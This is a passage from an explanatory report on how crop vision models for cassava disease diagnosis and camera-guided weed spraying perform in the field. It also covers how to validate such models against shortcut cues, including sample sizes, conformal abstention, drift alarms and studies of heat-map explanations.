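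## What is known from systems in use

Farmers use crop vision models in phone apps that diagnose disease and in sprayers that detect weeds with cameras. Field tests show that the accuracy of these systems can vary greatly with the phone, the weed species and the severity of symptoms. None of these tests established that a spurious correlation caused the errors, and some make other explanations more likely.

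The published results for the cauliflower models come from stored drone pictures of one field, not from harvests in which workers followed a model's advice. These results are therefore evidence about research prototypes rather than systems in use.

*Plant pest surveillance* lists several free phone apps, including Plantix, PlantVillage Nuru and Tumaini. In *Evaluating Plant Disease Detection Mobile Applications*, Siddiqua, Kabir and colleagues searched three app stores and found 606 apps, of which 17 met their criteria. They then rated the apps' features. A good rating for features doesn't mean that an app names the right disease. Testers can check that only on plants whose condition has been determined independently.

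### A cassava detector on a phone

Cassava is a staple root crop in much of Africa. Two viral diseases cause heavy losses: mosaic disease, which distorts the leaves when severe, and brown streak disease, which has fainter symptoms. Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019), in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, trained a detector on 2,415 pictures of cassava leaves, choosing those with the clearest symptoms. The pictures were taken with an ordinary digital camera in experimental fields in Tanzania.

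They then tested their own detector in a Tanzanian field, using a demonstration app on a Samsung phone. A cassava expert chose 40 leaves with each of the two diseases and 40 with green mite damage. Half the leaves in each group had mild symptoms and half had pronounced ones.

| Test pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original collection | 94.0% | 67.6% | 0.79 |
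| Phone pictures, pronounced symptoms | 91.9% | 39.3% | 0.54 |
| Phone pictures, mild symptoms | 75.0% | 16.8% | 0.26 |

When the detector reported a condition on a leaf with pronounced symptoms, it was usually right, but it missed most of the affected leaflets. Live video gave similar or slightly lower F1 scores, 0.48 for pronounced symptoms and 0.25 for mild ones. (The paper also reports an accuracy of 80.6% on phone pictures of pronounced symptoms. That can't be the share of all leaflets diagnosed correctly, because the recall was only 39.3%.)

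The detector probably did worse on mild symptoms than on pronounced ones because the symptoms themselves look different. Recall for mosaic disease fell from 33.6% on pronounced symptoms to 4.4% on mild ones, which lack the distorted leaf shape that the detector had learned from severe cases. A shortcut based on the camera or the weather can't easily explain the gap, since the researchers used the same phone for both and kept the light even by working under cloud or holding an umbrella over the leaves.

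The fall from 0.79 to 0.54 is harder to interpret because the camera, the plants and the day all changed at once. The detector may have relied on a property of the original camera's pictures, such as sharpness. Photographing the same leaves with both cameras would have tested this.

Every leaf in the field test had a disease or mite damage, so the test didn't measure how often the detector would raise false alarms on healthy plants. The researchers also arranged even light, which a farmer checking plants at noon won't have.

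### PlantVillage Nuru against extension officers and farmers

PlantVillage Nuru is a free, offline app from Penn State University, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and several crop research institutes. According to *Deep learning algorithms enable accurate identification of cassava varieties*, cassava farmers across Africa have used it widely. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) compared the app's diagnoses with those of the people who would otherwise make them. Some of these researchers had helped to develop the app, so the test was not independent.

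A team tested the Nuru phone app on 170 leaf pictures from a farm in Tanzania. Ten cassava experts agreed on a diagnosis for each picture. Researchers, farmers and agricultural extension officers (who advise farmers) saw each picture on a projector for 15 seconds. The team also pointed phones running Nuru at the same pictures on a laptop screen.

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
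| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version, average of five phones | 65% |
| Trained extension officers | 49% |
| Always answering "brown streak" | 41% |
| Nuru, 2018 version, average of four phones | 40% |
| Untrained extension officers | 32% |
| Trained farmers | 23% |
| Untrained farmers | 12% |

Brown streak alone was the right answer for 69 of the 170 pictures, which gives the 41% for a constant answer. The 2018 version of Nuru did no better than that on average, while the 2020 version was clearly better. (The paper's abstract gives higher ranges for people, 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers, but the 2020 version beat those too.)

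The comparison probably favours the app. A farmer in a field can turn a leaf over and look at the rest of the plant, which is impossible with a projected picture. The experts who set the correct answers also came from the same institute as those who had labelled Nuru's training pictures, so the app had been trained on judgements like those used to score it.

In 2018, Nuru's accuracy on identical pictures was 30% with one phone and 54% with another. This is good evidence that the way a phone captures an image can change the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that Nuru had learned a shortcut, because a poor camera may blur the symptoms. Reducing the better phone's images to the other phone's sharpness and running Nuru again would show whether lost detail explains the gap.

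In 2020, scores ranged only from 62% to 68%. Most of the phones were new, but one phone model was used in both tests, and its score rose from 34% to 68%. Better phones therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

Mrisho and colleagues also tested Nuru in a field, on six leaves from each of 50 plants. Judging one leaf at a time, it was right for 59% of leaves from plants with mosaic disease, 56% from those with mite damage, 21% from those with brown streak and 90% from those without symptoms.

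The 21% figure understates how well the app performed, because the researchers compared each answer with the diagnosis for the whole plant. Some leaves on an infected plant look healthy, and experts who saw pictures of the same leaves recognised brown streak in only 74% of them. The experts also missed some infections when they diagnosed whole plants. In a separate check on 75 plants, they had seen symptoms in 35 of the 44 plants in which laboratory tests found brown streak viruses.

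Using all six leaves raised Nuru's accuracy to 93% for mosaic disease, 93% for mite damage and 73% for brown streak, with 15 plants in each group. Checking more leaves can also produce more false alarms. If Nuru correctly labels 90% of healthy leaves as healthy and its errors are independent, it will label all six leaves of a healthy plant correctly 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. The share of healthy plants it would misdiagnose depends on how the app combines the six results, and a test with only five symptom-free plants could not measure that rate well.

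These results are for software from 2018 to 2020. They are a poor guide to current apps, or to the general chat assistants farmers can now send photographs to, because those use different models.

### Weeds that camera-guided sprayers miss

Testers can check a camera-guided sprayer's split-second decisions by adding dye to the herbicide. *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of See & Spray, a system from the tractor maker Deere. The researchers marked 7,971 weeds with stakes in corn, cotton and soybean fields in five US states, drove a 2022 test machine over them, and looked for blue dye on each one. Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology paid for the study, and three of the researchers work for Blue River.

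The software estimates the probability that it is looking at a weed and sprays if this exceeds a threshold. The driver chooses a sensitivity setting, which changes the threshold. For pigweeds 2.5 cm tall and wide, growing between soybean rows, the study's statistical model gives these results:

| Sensitivity | Threshold | Pigweeds sprayed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.4 | 91.1% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 73.3% |
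| Lowest | 0.9 | 53.2% |

The paper's summary gives a wider range of hit rates for pigweeds of typical size, from 98.0% down to 48.3%. The upper figure appears to describe spraying the whole field, so treating it as the camera's best result would overstate the camera's performance. The two rates correspond to odds of 49 to 1 and 0.93 to 1. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.019, the odds ratio the study reports for going from whole-field spraying to the lowest sensitivity.

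Wider weeds were easier to hit. Among weeds of equal size, yellow nutsedge was the hardest to hit, probably because a camera pointing down sees little of its thin, upright leaves. The software detected fewer weeds than the sprayer hit, because each detection switches on several nozzles and the spray also lands on undetected neighbours.

The hit rate was slightly lower for weeds within the crop row (94.9%) than for those between rows (96.1%). A detector that had learned the shortcut of treating anything in the row as crop would produce this pattern. But crop leaves also cover weeds in the row, and Avent and colleagues favour that explanation. A test with uncovered weeds in both positions would distinguish the two explanations.

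ONE SMART SPRAY, from Bosch and the chemical company BASF, deliberately uses crop rows to decide what to spray. Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control* that it finds the rows and sprays green plants between them. The team, which included one BASF employee, tested a research version in Kansas and Illinois with support from BASF.

When the corn had grown enough to hide the gaps between rows, the machine sprayed everything, a known weakness of this design. In 2023 it saved an average of $123 of herbicide per hectare in soybean but only $43 in corn, partly because of this weakness and partly because the corn field in Kansas had more weeds. The link between growth stage and unneeded spray is clear in this case because the designers chose the gaps as the cue and set the machine to spray everything when it couldn't detect them.

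Barnhart and colleagues judged weed control by estimating the weedy area 42 days after spraying. In one Kansas soybean field in 2023, the weedy area was 1.8% after whole-field spraying, 3.4% after spraying with the camera at its most sensitive setting, and 4.4% at its least sensitive. These figures can include weeds that came up after spraying, so they don't measure detection alone.

Manufacturers have dealt with changing light mainly through hardware. ONE SMART SPRAY has lamps beside its cameras, and Ecorobotix's ARA sprayer has lamps under a cover that blocks the sun. The effects of soil and crop residue are less clear. Barnhart and colleagues worked on untilled fields in Kansas and tilled ones in Illinois, but the sites also differed in rainfall and weed numbers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of residue.

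### Plants sprayed by mistake in Swiss meadows

Ecorobotix advertises "unmatched accuracy" for the ARA and says it helps growers cut input use by up to 95%. DGAV's *Essai d'application sélective basée sur la détection* (2023) reports a trial by the agriculture department of the Swiss canton of Vaud. Contractors used commercial ARA machines on 37 plots set aside for biodiversity, mostly to kill docks. Three to seven weeks later, a specialist in forage crops examined most of the plots.

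On half of the plots, the machines sprayed 5% of the area or less, which is consistent with the company's figure for savings. But the sprayed area depends heavily on the number of docks, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The machines treated at least 85% of the docks on more than half of the 27 plots where the department checked this. They did worse in meadows with many species, and some of the docks they missed were hidden under other plants.

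The survey of other plants covered 29 meadows. Teasel and mullein each grew in five, and the machines had sprayed each of them systematically in three. Common sorrel, a close relative of dock, grew in 16, and the machines had sprayed it systematically in two and occasionally in five. They confused sorrel with dock mainly while the sorrel was a low rosette, and distinguished the two better once it had begun to grow upwards.

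The software seems to have mistaken young teasel and mullein for dock, since they also form rosettes of broad leaves. The trial's results can't confirm this, because they don't separate misidentified plants from plants that stood next to a dock. The results may also leave out some errors, since a plant that had recovered from the herbicide would have counted as unsprayed.

### What a wrong answer costs

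The best threshold for a sprayer depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose an unneeded spray costs S, a missed weed costs M, and the probability of a weed is p. Spraying is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + M)

If the software's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only when an unneeded spray costs nine times as much as a missed weed, which is rarely the case for young pigweeds. Avent and colleagues suggest reserving the lowest sensitivity for jobs such as treating only large weeds.

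Barnhart and colleagues point out that spraying a crop plant by mistake does little harm if the crop tolerates the herbicide. The loss is then mostly wasted herbicide. In a biodiversity meadow, the same mistake kills a plant the meadow is meant to protect.

The harm from missed weeds can take years to appear. The University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* describes a field trial in which the low sensitivity setting increased the population of Palmer amaranth, a pigweed, by 280% each year. At that rate, 10 plants become 38 after one year and 144 after two. But soybean yield was about four bushels per acre higher at this setting, probably because herbicide injured the crop less.

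Yield is therefore a poor test of whether a sprayer misses weeds. Koenig Equipment, a machinery dealer, concludes that the systems controlled weeds effectively because yields in a seed company's 2025 trial matched those from whole-field spraying. But the Arkansas trial shows that a good harvest can coincide with a rapidly growing weed problem. Koenig also puts the financial gain from See & Spray at $3.24 per acre, which leaves little money for extra weed control in later years.

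For cassava, a missed infection is often a more serious error than a false alarm, which may lead a farmer to destroy one healthy plant. Farmers grow new plants from the stems of old ones, so a farmer who trusts a wrong "healthy" diagnosis may plant infected stems across the next field. Removing infected plants early is one of the main ways to control both viruses, but early infections may have the mild symptoms that the phone detectors were worst at recognising.

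If a model classifies an unripe cauliflower as ready to harvest, a worker who feels the head before cutting loses a few seconds, but a machine that cuts automatically wastes the head. If the model classifies a ripe head as unready, the grower can still cut it on the next pass, unless it is past its best by then.

### Why it is hard to trace a field error to a cue

Few people outside a company can run the experiments that would expose a shortcut in its product. Saliency maps such as Grad-CAM require access to the network, and retraining also requires the training pictures. Avent and colleagues note that drivers don't know which threshold each sensitivity setting uses, and that the company may change the thresholds from year to year. Nuru is a partial exception because its developers have published its diagnostic models.

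An outsider could still test a product on altered pictures, but would first need to know that the product had made a mistake. Ordinary herbicide has no blue dye to show where it was sprayed, and a farmer who pulls up a cassava plant destroys the evidence of whether it was infected. Many users also can't recognise an error. The farmers in the Nuru study were much less accurate than the app, and two weeks of using the app barely changed the extension officers' scores.

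When a user does notice an error, the picture and the conditions that led to the error may be gone. A grower who finds a surviving patch of weeds will probably spray it again and has little reason to report it. Researchers lose records too. Barnhart and colleagues could not calculate full-season herbicide costs for 2022 because a fault in the machine's data decoder had destroyed part of the spraying data. A software update may also have replaced the version that made the mistake. Without the original picture and model, nobody can change the suspected cue and check whether the model's answer changes.

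## Validating a crop vision model and deciding how far to trust it

Validation has to start before anyone takes a picture, because a developer who starts looking for shortcuts afterwards can test only the combinations the photographs contain. If every ready cauliflower was photographed in sunshine and every unready one under cloud, no analysis of those pictures can show whether a model relies on ripeness or light. Noyan recommends borrowing from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics for planning data collection. The collectors name the nuisance factors in advance, then either hold each one constant or randomise it.

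### Planning the pictures around suspected cues

Agronomists can name many of the suspected cues because they know what tends to change along with the trait. The experts who reviewed Paudel and colleagues' yield model, for example, knew that irrigation is common where French wheat yields are low. Agronomists are less likely to think of a dirty lens or an annotator's habits, so the photographers and annotators should add to the list. A pilot of a few hundred pictures can catch some of the cues that nobody lists. If a simple classifier can predict the label from the date, plot and camera alone, the collectors can change their plan before the full collection begins.

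If a cue is made equally common in every class, the cue alone no longer helps a model guess the label. Suppose a photographer takes pictures of 200 ready and 200 unready plants. If 160 of the ready plants and 40 of the unready ones are in sunshine, 80% of the sunny pictures show ready plants. If 100 of each are in sunshine, the figure is 50%. Keeping the light constant with lamps under a hood would also remove the cue, but then the test wouldn't measure how the model performs without the hood.

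Photographing plants in random order protects against factors that nobody thought of, because it spreads them over both classes. If a photographer takes all the diseased plants before lunch and all the healthy ones afterwards, the disease becomes linked to the angle of the sun and the dust on the lens.

Nobody can assign ripeness at random, and within one planting it increases with the date. A farm can weaken this correlation by planting in batches a few weeks apart, so that each visit includes plants at several stages of ripeness. For disease, the photographer can photograph each sick plant and the nearest healthy one of the same variety within a minute of each other.

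Every picture needs a record of its date and time, light, camera, plot, variety, planting date, plant number and annotator. The plant number lets developers keep repeat pictures of one plant on the same side of a train-test split. Testers need the other entries to calculate accuracy separately for each condition and to run independence tests on those properties.

### A test and a stopping rule for each cue

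The best test for a cue depends on what the testers can change. They can edit the brightness of an existing picture, but they can't change the date it was taken, so to test for date they have to compare plants photographed on the same day. The limits in this table are illustrative, and a real team would set them based on how serious each kind of error is.

| Suspected cue | Test before release | Result that stops release |
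|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Brighten and darken the same pictures within the normal range | More than 5% of answers change |
| Date | Measure accuracy among plants photographed on the same day | Average class accuracy below 65% on any day with both classes |
| Soil or backdrop | Put the same plants on other backgrounds | More than 5% of answers change |
| Camera | Photograph the same plants with every supported camera | Answers differ for more than 5% of plants |
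| Field or variety | Keep whole fields or varieties out of training (a blocked split) | Accuracy below the required level in any field |
| Annotation style | Have two annotators label the same pictures | Box sizes differ more between annotators than between real symptoms |

The team should write these limits down before seeing the results, as Wang did for the black rot experiment, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a failure doesn't count. The rule also has to cover unclear results. If a model must be at least 70% accurate and the test puts its accuracy between 66% and 79%, the test has not established whether the model meets the requirement. Under a cautious rule, the team would delay the release until testing on more pictures settles the matter.

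The final test pictures must not be used to make earlier choices about the model. The harvest-readiness model that used a series of pictures was 89.3% accurate on the pictures that guided its design and 76.3% accurate on the separate test set. Noyan considers the most critical step to be collecting a separate dataset that matches the intended use and reporting the model's performance on it.

### What 194 test pictures can establish

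Kierdorf and Roscher's unadjusted cauliflower classifier was right for 72.41% of 194 test pictures. Another sample of 194 plants would have given a somewhat different figure. If each picture is an independent draw from the plants of interest, the usual 95% interval extends on either side of the measured accuracy p by

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.7241 and n = 194, the margin of error is 0.063, so the interval runs from about 66% to 79%. Across repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy. Always answering "ready" would probably score roughly 70%, which is within the interval, so the overall accuracy alone doesn't establish that the model beats a constant answer.

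Suppose 20 of the 194 pictures show plants under heavy cloud, and the model is right for 72% of them. The same formula gives an interval of almost 20 points either way, from about 53% to 92%, so the model could be close to useless under cloud or more accurate there than in any other conditions.

Both intervals are too narrow, because the pictures are not independent. Neighbouring plants share soil and weather, and one plant can appear on several dates. If the model misjudges one plant because of the light, it will probably misjudge the plant beside it too, so the second picture adds less information than the formula assumes. A common correction replaces n with an effective sample size,

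n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the average number of pictures in a group and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within groups, from 0 for no clustering to 1 for groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong. The test pictures come from four dates, about 48 per date. Even with a ρ of only 0.05, the 194 pictures would be worth about 57 independent ones, and the interval would widen from 6 points either way to nearly 12. If the 20 cloudy pictures were of ten plants photographed twice, with a ρ of 0.5, their interval would widen to 24 points. These values of ρ are guesses, and four dates are too few to estimate it well.

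### Reporting the worst group

A model's overall accuracy can hide its failure on one group of pictures. If 90% of the pictures are sunny and the rest are cloudy, a model that is right for 78% of the sunny ones but only 18% of the cloudy ones has an overall accuracy of 72%. A validation report should therefore give the accuracy in the worst group, with its confidence interval and the number of pictures in that group.

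The lowest score among several small groups will look bad even if the model is equally good in all of them. With ten groups of 20 independent pictures and a true accuracy of 72% in each, the lowest score would average about 57%. The team can limit this problem by choosing a few groups in advance, based on the list of suspected cues, and by taking new pictures of the worst group to check whether its score is still low.

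Each group also needs enough pictures to estimate its accuracy precisely. For an accuracy near 72%, an estimate to within 10 percentage points requires 77 independent pictures, and one to within 5 points requires 307. A team that wants to examine ready and unready plants separately, in sun and under cloud, would need at least 4 × 77 = 308 pictures to estimate each group's accuracy to within 10 points. It would need more if the plants are neighbours, because their pictures may not be independent.

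### How many fields a test needs

No number of pictures from one field can measure how much accuracy varies between fields. To estimate the average accuracy over a region, the team has to treat each field as one observation. Suppose the accuracies measured in different fields have a standard deviation (a typical distance from their average) of 10 points. The interval for the average is then

t × 10 / √(number of fields)

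where t replaces 1.96 and is larger for small samples, because a few fields give only a rough idea of the spread.

| Fields in the test | 95% interval for average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90 points either way |
| 5 | 12 points either way |
| 10 | 7 points either way |
| 20 | 5 points either way |

Spreading the same number of pictures over more fields is usually better. If true accuracy varies between fields with a standard deviation of 10 points, 1,000 pictures split evenly across 10 fields give an interval of about 8 points either way, compared with about 4 points if they are split evenly across 50 fields.

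A grower cares less about the model's regional average than about the chance that it will fail on their own farm. If the model passes in all k test fields, the highest failure rate q that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − q)ᵏ = 0.05. For ten fields, q is 26%, so a model that passes in all ten could still fail in a quarter of all fields. Bringing q below 10% requires 29 fields without a failure, and bringing it below 5% requires 59. This calculation assumes that the team drew the test fields at random from those where growers will use the model, so it doesn't apply if the test fields all belong to one farmer.

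Few crop studies have tested that many fields. A team with only five fields can still release a model for limited use, for example on those farms and with a worker confirming each answer, and add more fields over time.

### Abstaining when the model is unsure

After release, a model can pass doubtful cases to a person. Conformal prediction is a systematic way to decide which cases are doubtful. It returns a set of possible labels that contains the true label at least a preset percentage of the time, such as 90%. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the common "split" version needs separate images for training, calibration and testing.

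For a cauliflower model, the developers might set aside 99 calibration plants. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a higher value means a worse prediction. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.65, the software will include every label with a probability of at least 0.35. A plant with a probability of 0.80 for "ready" gets only that label. A plant with 0.55 for "ready" and 0.45 for "not ready" gets both labels, so the worker needs to feel the head.

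The 90% is an average over all plants. If nine-tenths of the plants are in sunshine and their sets contain the right label 95% of the time, the rate under cloud could be as low as 45% and the guarantee would still hold. *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* uses a method meant to reach the target rate within each group as well, which again requires enough calibration pictures from each group.

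Abstention would not catch a shortcut that produces confident predictions. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability of "ready" to any plant in bright light, and most plants seen on bright days in the calibration season were ripe. On a sunny morning early the next season, the software will return the single label "ready" for a field of unripe heads. The guarantee no longer holds, because it applies only if the new plants resemble the calibration plants, but the grower could not tell this from the output.

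Reliability scores, such as those from saliency clusters, have a similar weakness. They are based on how often the model was wrong about similar cases, so a prediction that relies on a shortcut would score well if that shortcut gave right answers on the validation images.

### Drift alarms and hand checks

A drift alarm compares incoming pictures with those from validation. The software might record the average brightness of the pictures from each flight and alert the grower if it falls outside the range in the validation pictures. It could do the same for plant age, season or camera model. An alarm means that nobody has tested the model under those conditions, though its results may still be correct.

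Separate alarms for each property can miss a new combination. If the validation pictures were dim in August and bright in September, a bright August day would set off neither the brightness alarm nor the date alarm, but a model that judges readiness by brightness would fail on it. The alarm should therefore cover date and brightness together. An alarm on the model's answers is also useful. If the share of "ready" plants jumps from 20% to 70% in two days, either the crop has ripened quickly or something else has changed, and a worker can find out which by feeling 30 heads.

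If a model relies on a shortcut in normal-looking images, only comparing its predictions with the true state of the plants can reveal it. The checks must include a random sample of confident predictions, because workers who check only doubtful cases will miss the confident errors. A harvest crew already feels each head before cutting, so checking the plants that the model classifies as ready adds little work. The crew must also check some plants classified as unready, and must do so soon because *GrowliFlower* reports a harvest window of only about a week.

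*Situational Vulnerability and Social Firewalls* (Porfírio, Santos and Madeira, 2026) describes a focus group on vineyard diagnosis with 4 senior agronomists and 9 students, in which one student suggested confirming at least 15 of every 100 diagnoses in the field. If 5% of the diagnoses are wrong, 15 random checks have about a 54% chance of finding at least one error, while 59 checks have a 95% chance. If a cauliflower model is expected to be wrong more than a quarter of the time, a grower learns little from finding an error. Fifteen checks would estimate its accuracy only to within about 23 percentage points either way, so the grower would have to combine several rounds of checks, keeping a separate tally for each kind of weather.

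| Safeguard | What sets it off | Would it catch a confident shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Similar probabilities for several labels | No |
| Reliability score | Resemblance to past errors | No, if the shortcut worked on the validation pictures |
| Drift alarm | Conditions outside those in validation | Only if someone thought to monitor the cue or combination |
| Random hand checks | Wrong answers | Yes, with enough checks under the conditions where it fails |

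### Whether explanations help users catch errors

Some developers want to show users a heat map with each diagnosis, so that an agronomist can reject the diagnosis if the map highlights bare soil. *FedXCrop* (2026) gives this as a reason for explaining disease models. Amara and colleagues expect concept explanations to increase plant experts' and farmers' trust. Porfírio, Madeira and Santos (2025), in *Exploring Explainable AI Techniques for Plant Disease Classification in Digital Agriculture*, hope explanations will lead to better-informed decisions.

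More trust is useful only if the model is reliable. Amara and colleagues' own network appeared to use backdrops to identify some diseases, so a farmer should trust it less. The maps can also mislead the people who make them. *FedXCrop* cites work in which some mapping methods produced nearly the same map for a trained network and for one with random filter values. Yet *SugarcaneShuffleNet* (2025) presents Grad-CAM maps as confirmation that its deployed model relies on real disease symptoms. In the 2025 study of disease classification, Grad-CAM marked the centre of a plant's foliage as unimportant, while occlusion mapping ranked it among the most important regions. A farmer would see a different reason for the same diagnosis depending on which method the developer chose.

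The most direct test in agriculture, in Sequeira's *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming* (2025), had only nine participants, all agronomy professionals. They judged diagnoses of grape, potato and apple leaves. Each person saw one diagnosis alone, one with a Grad-CAM map and one with a picture of a similar case, in varied order. Some diagnoses were deliberately wrong.

| Measure | Diagnosis only | Heat map | Similar case |
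|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis rejected | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.10 | 5.60 | 5.90 |
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| Participants' first choice | 0 | 2 | 7 |

With the heat map, average confidence was higher, but nobody caught an error. One participant mistook the map for a temperature reading. Sceptics fear this combination of higher confidence and uncaught errors, but with nine people, 33% means three at most, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

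In larger experiments on mushroom picking, similar pictures also helped people more than heat maps did. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes an online study in which 410 people used a simulated app to decide whether mushrooms were edible. Those who saw both a Grad-CAM heat map and similar pictures made more correct decisions than those who saw only the predictions. The result held for 328 visitors at an art festival, many of whom said they had mostly looked at the similar pictures. A third study, with 501 people, tested the methods separately, and similar pictures helped most. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) adds that explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or to trust a right one.

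A medical experiment came closer to testing a shortcut by showing clinicians some predictions from a sound model and some from a deliberately biased one. The clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that their accuracy without help was about 73%. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that the sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model significantly reduced accuracy even when clinicians saw explanations.

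The average benefit of adding explanations to a model's predictions is close to zero. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks, with about 7,700 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over predictions alone, which is less than one percentage point if people's accuracies typically differ from the average by 10 points. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Predictions and explanations together improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

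Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, so the apparent advantage of similar cases is uncertain. A similar case can also share the misleading cue. If a model matches two leaves because both lie on purple card, the farmer may see two spotted leaves and feel reassured.

These averages leave open whether a particular explanation helps with a particular kind of error. An agronomist can object to a heat map that highlights the soil, but a model that relies on a brightness shortcut may produce a map that highlights the leaves, as a good map would. Developers should therefore test whether heat maps help users catch the kinds of error they fear before counting the maps as a safeguard. They could show two groups of agronomists the same wrong diagnoses, mixed with correct ones, and give only one group the maps. If 10% of people reject a given wrong diagnosis without a map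 and 33% would reject it with one, about 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developers would also need to count the correct diagnoses each group rejected.

Confidence scores need the same scrutiny. Porfírio, Santos and Madeira's participants discussed a model that was 95% confident of a pest when their own inspection had found no symptoms. Even experienced agronomists expected to doubt their own inspection. They also expected to recheck every alert in the first year and to relax their checks after a run of correct ones, although they felt that their responsibility to farmers would keep them careful. These are predictions, since none of the participants had used such a system at work.

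### When a proxy cue is good enough

The case for accepting proxies is strongest for a crop like cauliflower. Leaves cover the head, so almost any estimate of its size from images has to rely on something else, such as the spread of the leaves. A ban on all proxies would therefore exclude the model. *Testing for Feature Relevance* (2017) supports accepting proxies, because it defines a feature as relevant if it has a stable statistical relationship with the outcome, even if the feature doesn't cause the outcome and the two are linked through a confounder such as the weather.

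By this reasoning, a grower should care whether the link holds where the model will be used. In a greenhouse with controlled temperature, fixed lamps, one variety and one camera, plant age may predict ripeness better than a blurred view of the leaves. If workers also measure a random sample of heads every week, they will notice when the link weakens. Refusing to use plant age there would lower accuracy without protecting anyone.

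But few farms stay that stable. The weather varies from year to year, and growers change varieties, cameras and planting dates. A run of good seasons is also weak evidence of stability. By the same calculation as for the fields, a link that has held for five seasons in a row could still fail in up to 45% of seasons.

Proxies also tend to fail for many plants at once. A model that misjudges heads covered by leaves makes scattered mistakes, which a crew can work around. If a model relies on the date, a cold spring can make it wrong about the whole field in the same direction, just when the grower is deciding whether to hire a crew.

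Both arguments depend on the link being stable, which is more likely for some proxies than for others. The leaves of a cauliflower change because the plant is maturing, so that link will probably hold when the weather changes. Brightness is linked to ripeness only through the weather and the flight schedule, and one cloudy harvest week can break that link. It therefore makes sense to demand more evidence for a cue like brightness, including tests in seasons when the weather and the crop's development did not line up in the usual way.

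A model's usefulness also depends on how much work it takes to check. If a date-based model needs 60 hand measurements a week to be safe, and a worker could judge the field from those measurements alone, the model adds nothing. In a greenhouse with thousands of plants under the same conditions, the same 60 measurements could support decisions about all of them. On a farm with ten small fields that differ in variety and planting date, each field would need its own sample.
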